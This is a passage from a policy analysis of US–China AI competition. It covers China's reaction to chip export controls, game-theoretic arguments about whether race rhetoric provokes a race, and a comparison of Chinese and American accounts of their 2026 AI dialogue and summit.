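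China reacted most strongly to export controls. Chan identifies two shocks: the first Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei and on chip-making machines, and the Biden administration's controls of 2022 and 2023. China had already set out plans in 2014 to lead the world in semiconductors by 2030, and the controls made that goal far more urgent. Chan compares the resulting programme to the Manhattan Project.

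Sales figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, and Chinese chips had 41% in 2025. But Washington had banned Nvidia's best products, so its share would have fallen even if Beijing had done nothing. The small number of Chinese orders for the H200, which Bessent mentioned in November, is better evidence, because Chinese companies could have bought those chips with a licence. China has thus shown that it can respond to American pressure with a national crash programme, though it aimed that programme at chips, which would be useful for AGI but also for almost everything else that Beijing wants from AI.

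The American models of 2026 are the closest thing China has had to a reason to race. Claude Mythos reportedly prompted DeepSeek to raise money and Chinese officials to press the country's companies to match the model. But these accounts come from the press rather than official texts, and a government could want to match the model's hacking ability without wanting AGI.

Beijing can also respond to US chip restrictions by being friendlier to Washington. On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi still met Trump at the airport, breaking nearly five decades of precedent, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* in The Straits Times. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told the newspaper that China needed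 to stop the "spiral of additional export controls".

### Can talk of a race start one?

Mateusz warns that an American Manhattan Project for AGI could start the race it was meant to win. His main precedent is the Soviet bomb program, which began during the Second World War but sped up after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Rendall and colleagues describe the same problem as a security dilemma, in which steps one country takes to protect itself make another feel less safe.

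The assurance game shows how this could happen. Suppose Beijing thinks there is an 80% chance that Washington will hold back. China's average payoff is then 3.2 from holding back and 2.8 from racing. If American speeches and spending lower that estimate to 50%, the average payoffs become 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing. China starts to race, the Americans take this as proof that they were right, and both countries end up with a payoff of 2, even though neither has changed its goals.

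But the argument holds only if China is close to that threshold. In a prisoner's dilemma, both countries would race anyway, and in the follower's version, China would keep following however alarming American statements were. To change China's choice in either case, American rhetoric would also have to change the payoffs, such as by persuading Chinese leaders that AGI brings lasting dominance. That rhetoric has not persuaded Di Dongsheng, the Renmin University professor who doubts that anyone will reach AGI.

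So far, American calls for an AI race have not visibly pushed China into one. A congressional commission called for an American AGI project in 2024, and by March 2026 China's planners had only told officials to "explore" AGI. Beijing may have treated the proposal as advice that Washington was free to ignore. It would probably take a funded government project much more seriously.

### What diplomacy reveals about restraint

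China has been proposing international rules for AI since October 2023, when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. The 2023 initiative supports human control and risk-based testing, but it also opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", which would include American chip controls. China would give up little under such rules and could gain a lot, so it might propose them whether it wanted to hold back or wanted to race and needed chips.

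Talks with Washington are a better test, because each side can ask the other for something. On 20 September 2026, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led trade talks in New York that also covered AI. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The governments had already held AI talks in Geneva in 2024. After the New York talks, Xi visited Washington, and the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

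The next table compares the two governments' accounts. The Chinese column draws on Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and two Global Times summit reports, *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) and *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The American column draws on Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Bessent's remarks, and WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

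| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue agreed in September | Exchanges on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November |
| AI incidents | A communication channel | A direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents |
| Competition | The two countries compete but have more reasons to cooperate, and should not guard against each other | Competition continues, and American laboratories must keep their lead |
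| Meeting in November | Both should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control | "Joint guardrails", without details; people must be involved in any major military action |

The American name for the talks, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", makes them sound more dramatic than they were. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue need not be about systems far more capable than people. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but Xinhua's announcement called the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

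The accounts of November differ more in substance. Bessent described a specific agreement about military decisions, whereas the Chinese report gives only Xi's general call for human control. The two are compatible, but foreigners should be careful about holding Beijing to a promise they know only from an American official's television interview. Trump's "joint guardrails" are even vaguer, because he did not explain what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

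It is also unclear how much the two governments have put into practice. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. A caption on a Caixin commentary by Gilad Abiri (2026), published on 24 November, still described the next round of the dialogue as due that month.

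The talks are weak evidence that China would restrain itself. Neither account of them includes any limit on how much compute a developer can use, how capable a model can be or how fast anyone can build one. Countries can discuss risks while they race, as Washington and Moscow did when they set up their hotline in 1963 and went on adding nuclear weapons for years. Beijing also had a more immediate reason to be agreeable in November, because it wanted to head off more chip controls.

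If Chinese and American testers compared methods, each government might find it easier to judge what the other's laboratories were doing, and promises to hold back would become more believable. China also has a selfish reason to want American restraint. In the follower's version of the game, China's payoff is 4 if the United States holds back and only 1 if the United States races. But the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September came with chip controls meant to keep China behind, so Beijing would have had to accept permanent second place along with the lower risk. Neither account of the summit reports Xi offering to limit Chinese training in return for an American slowdown without those controls.
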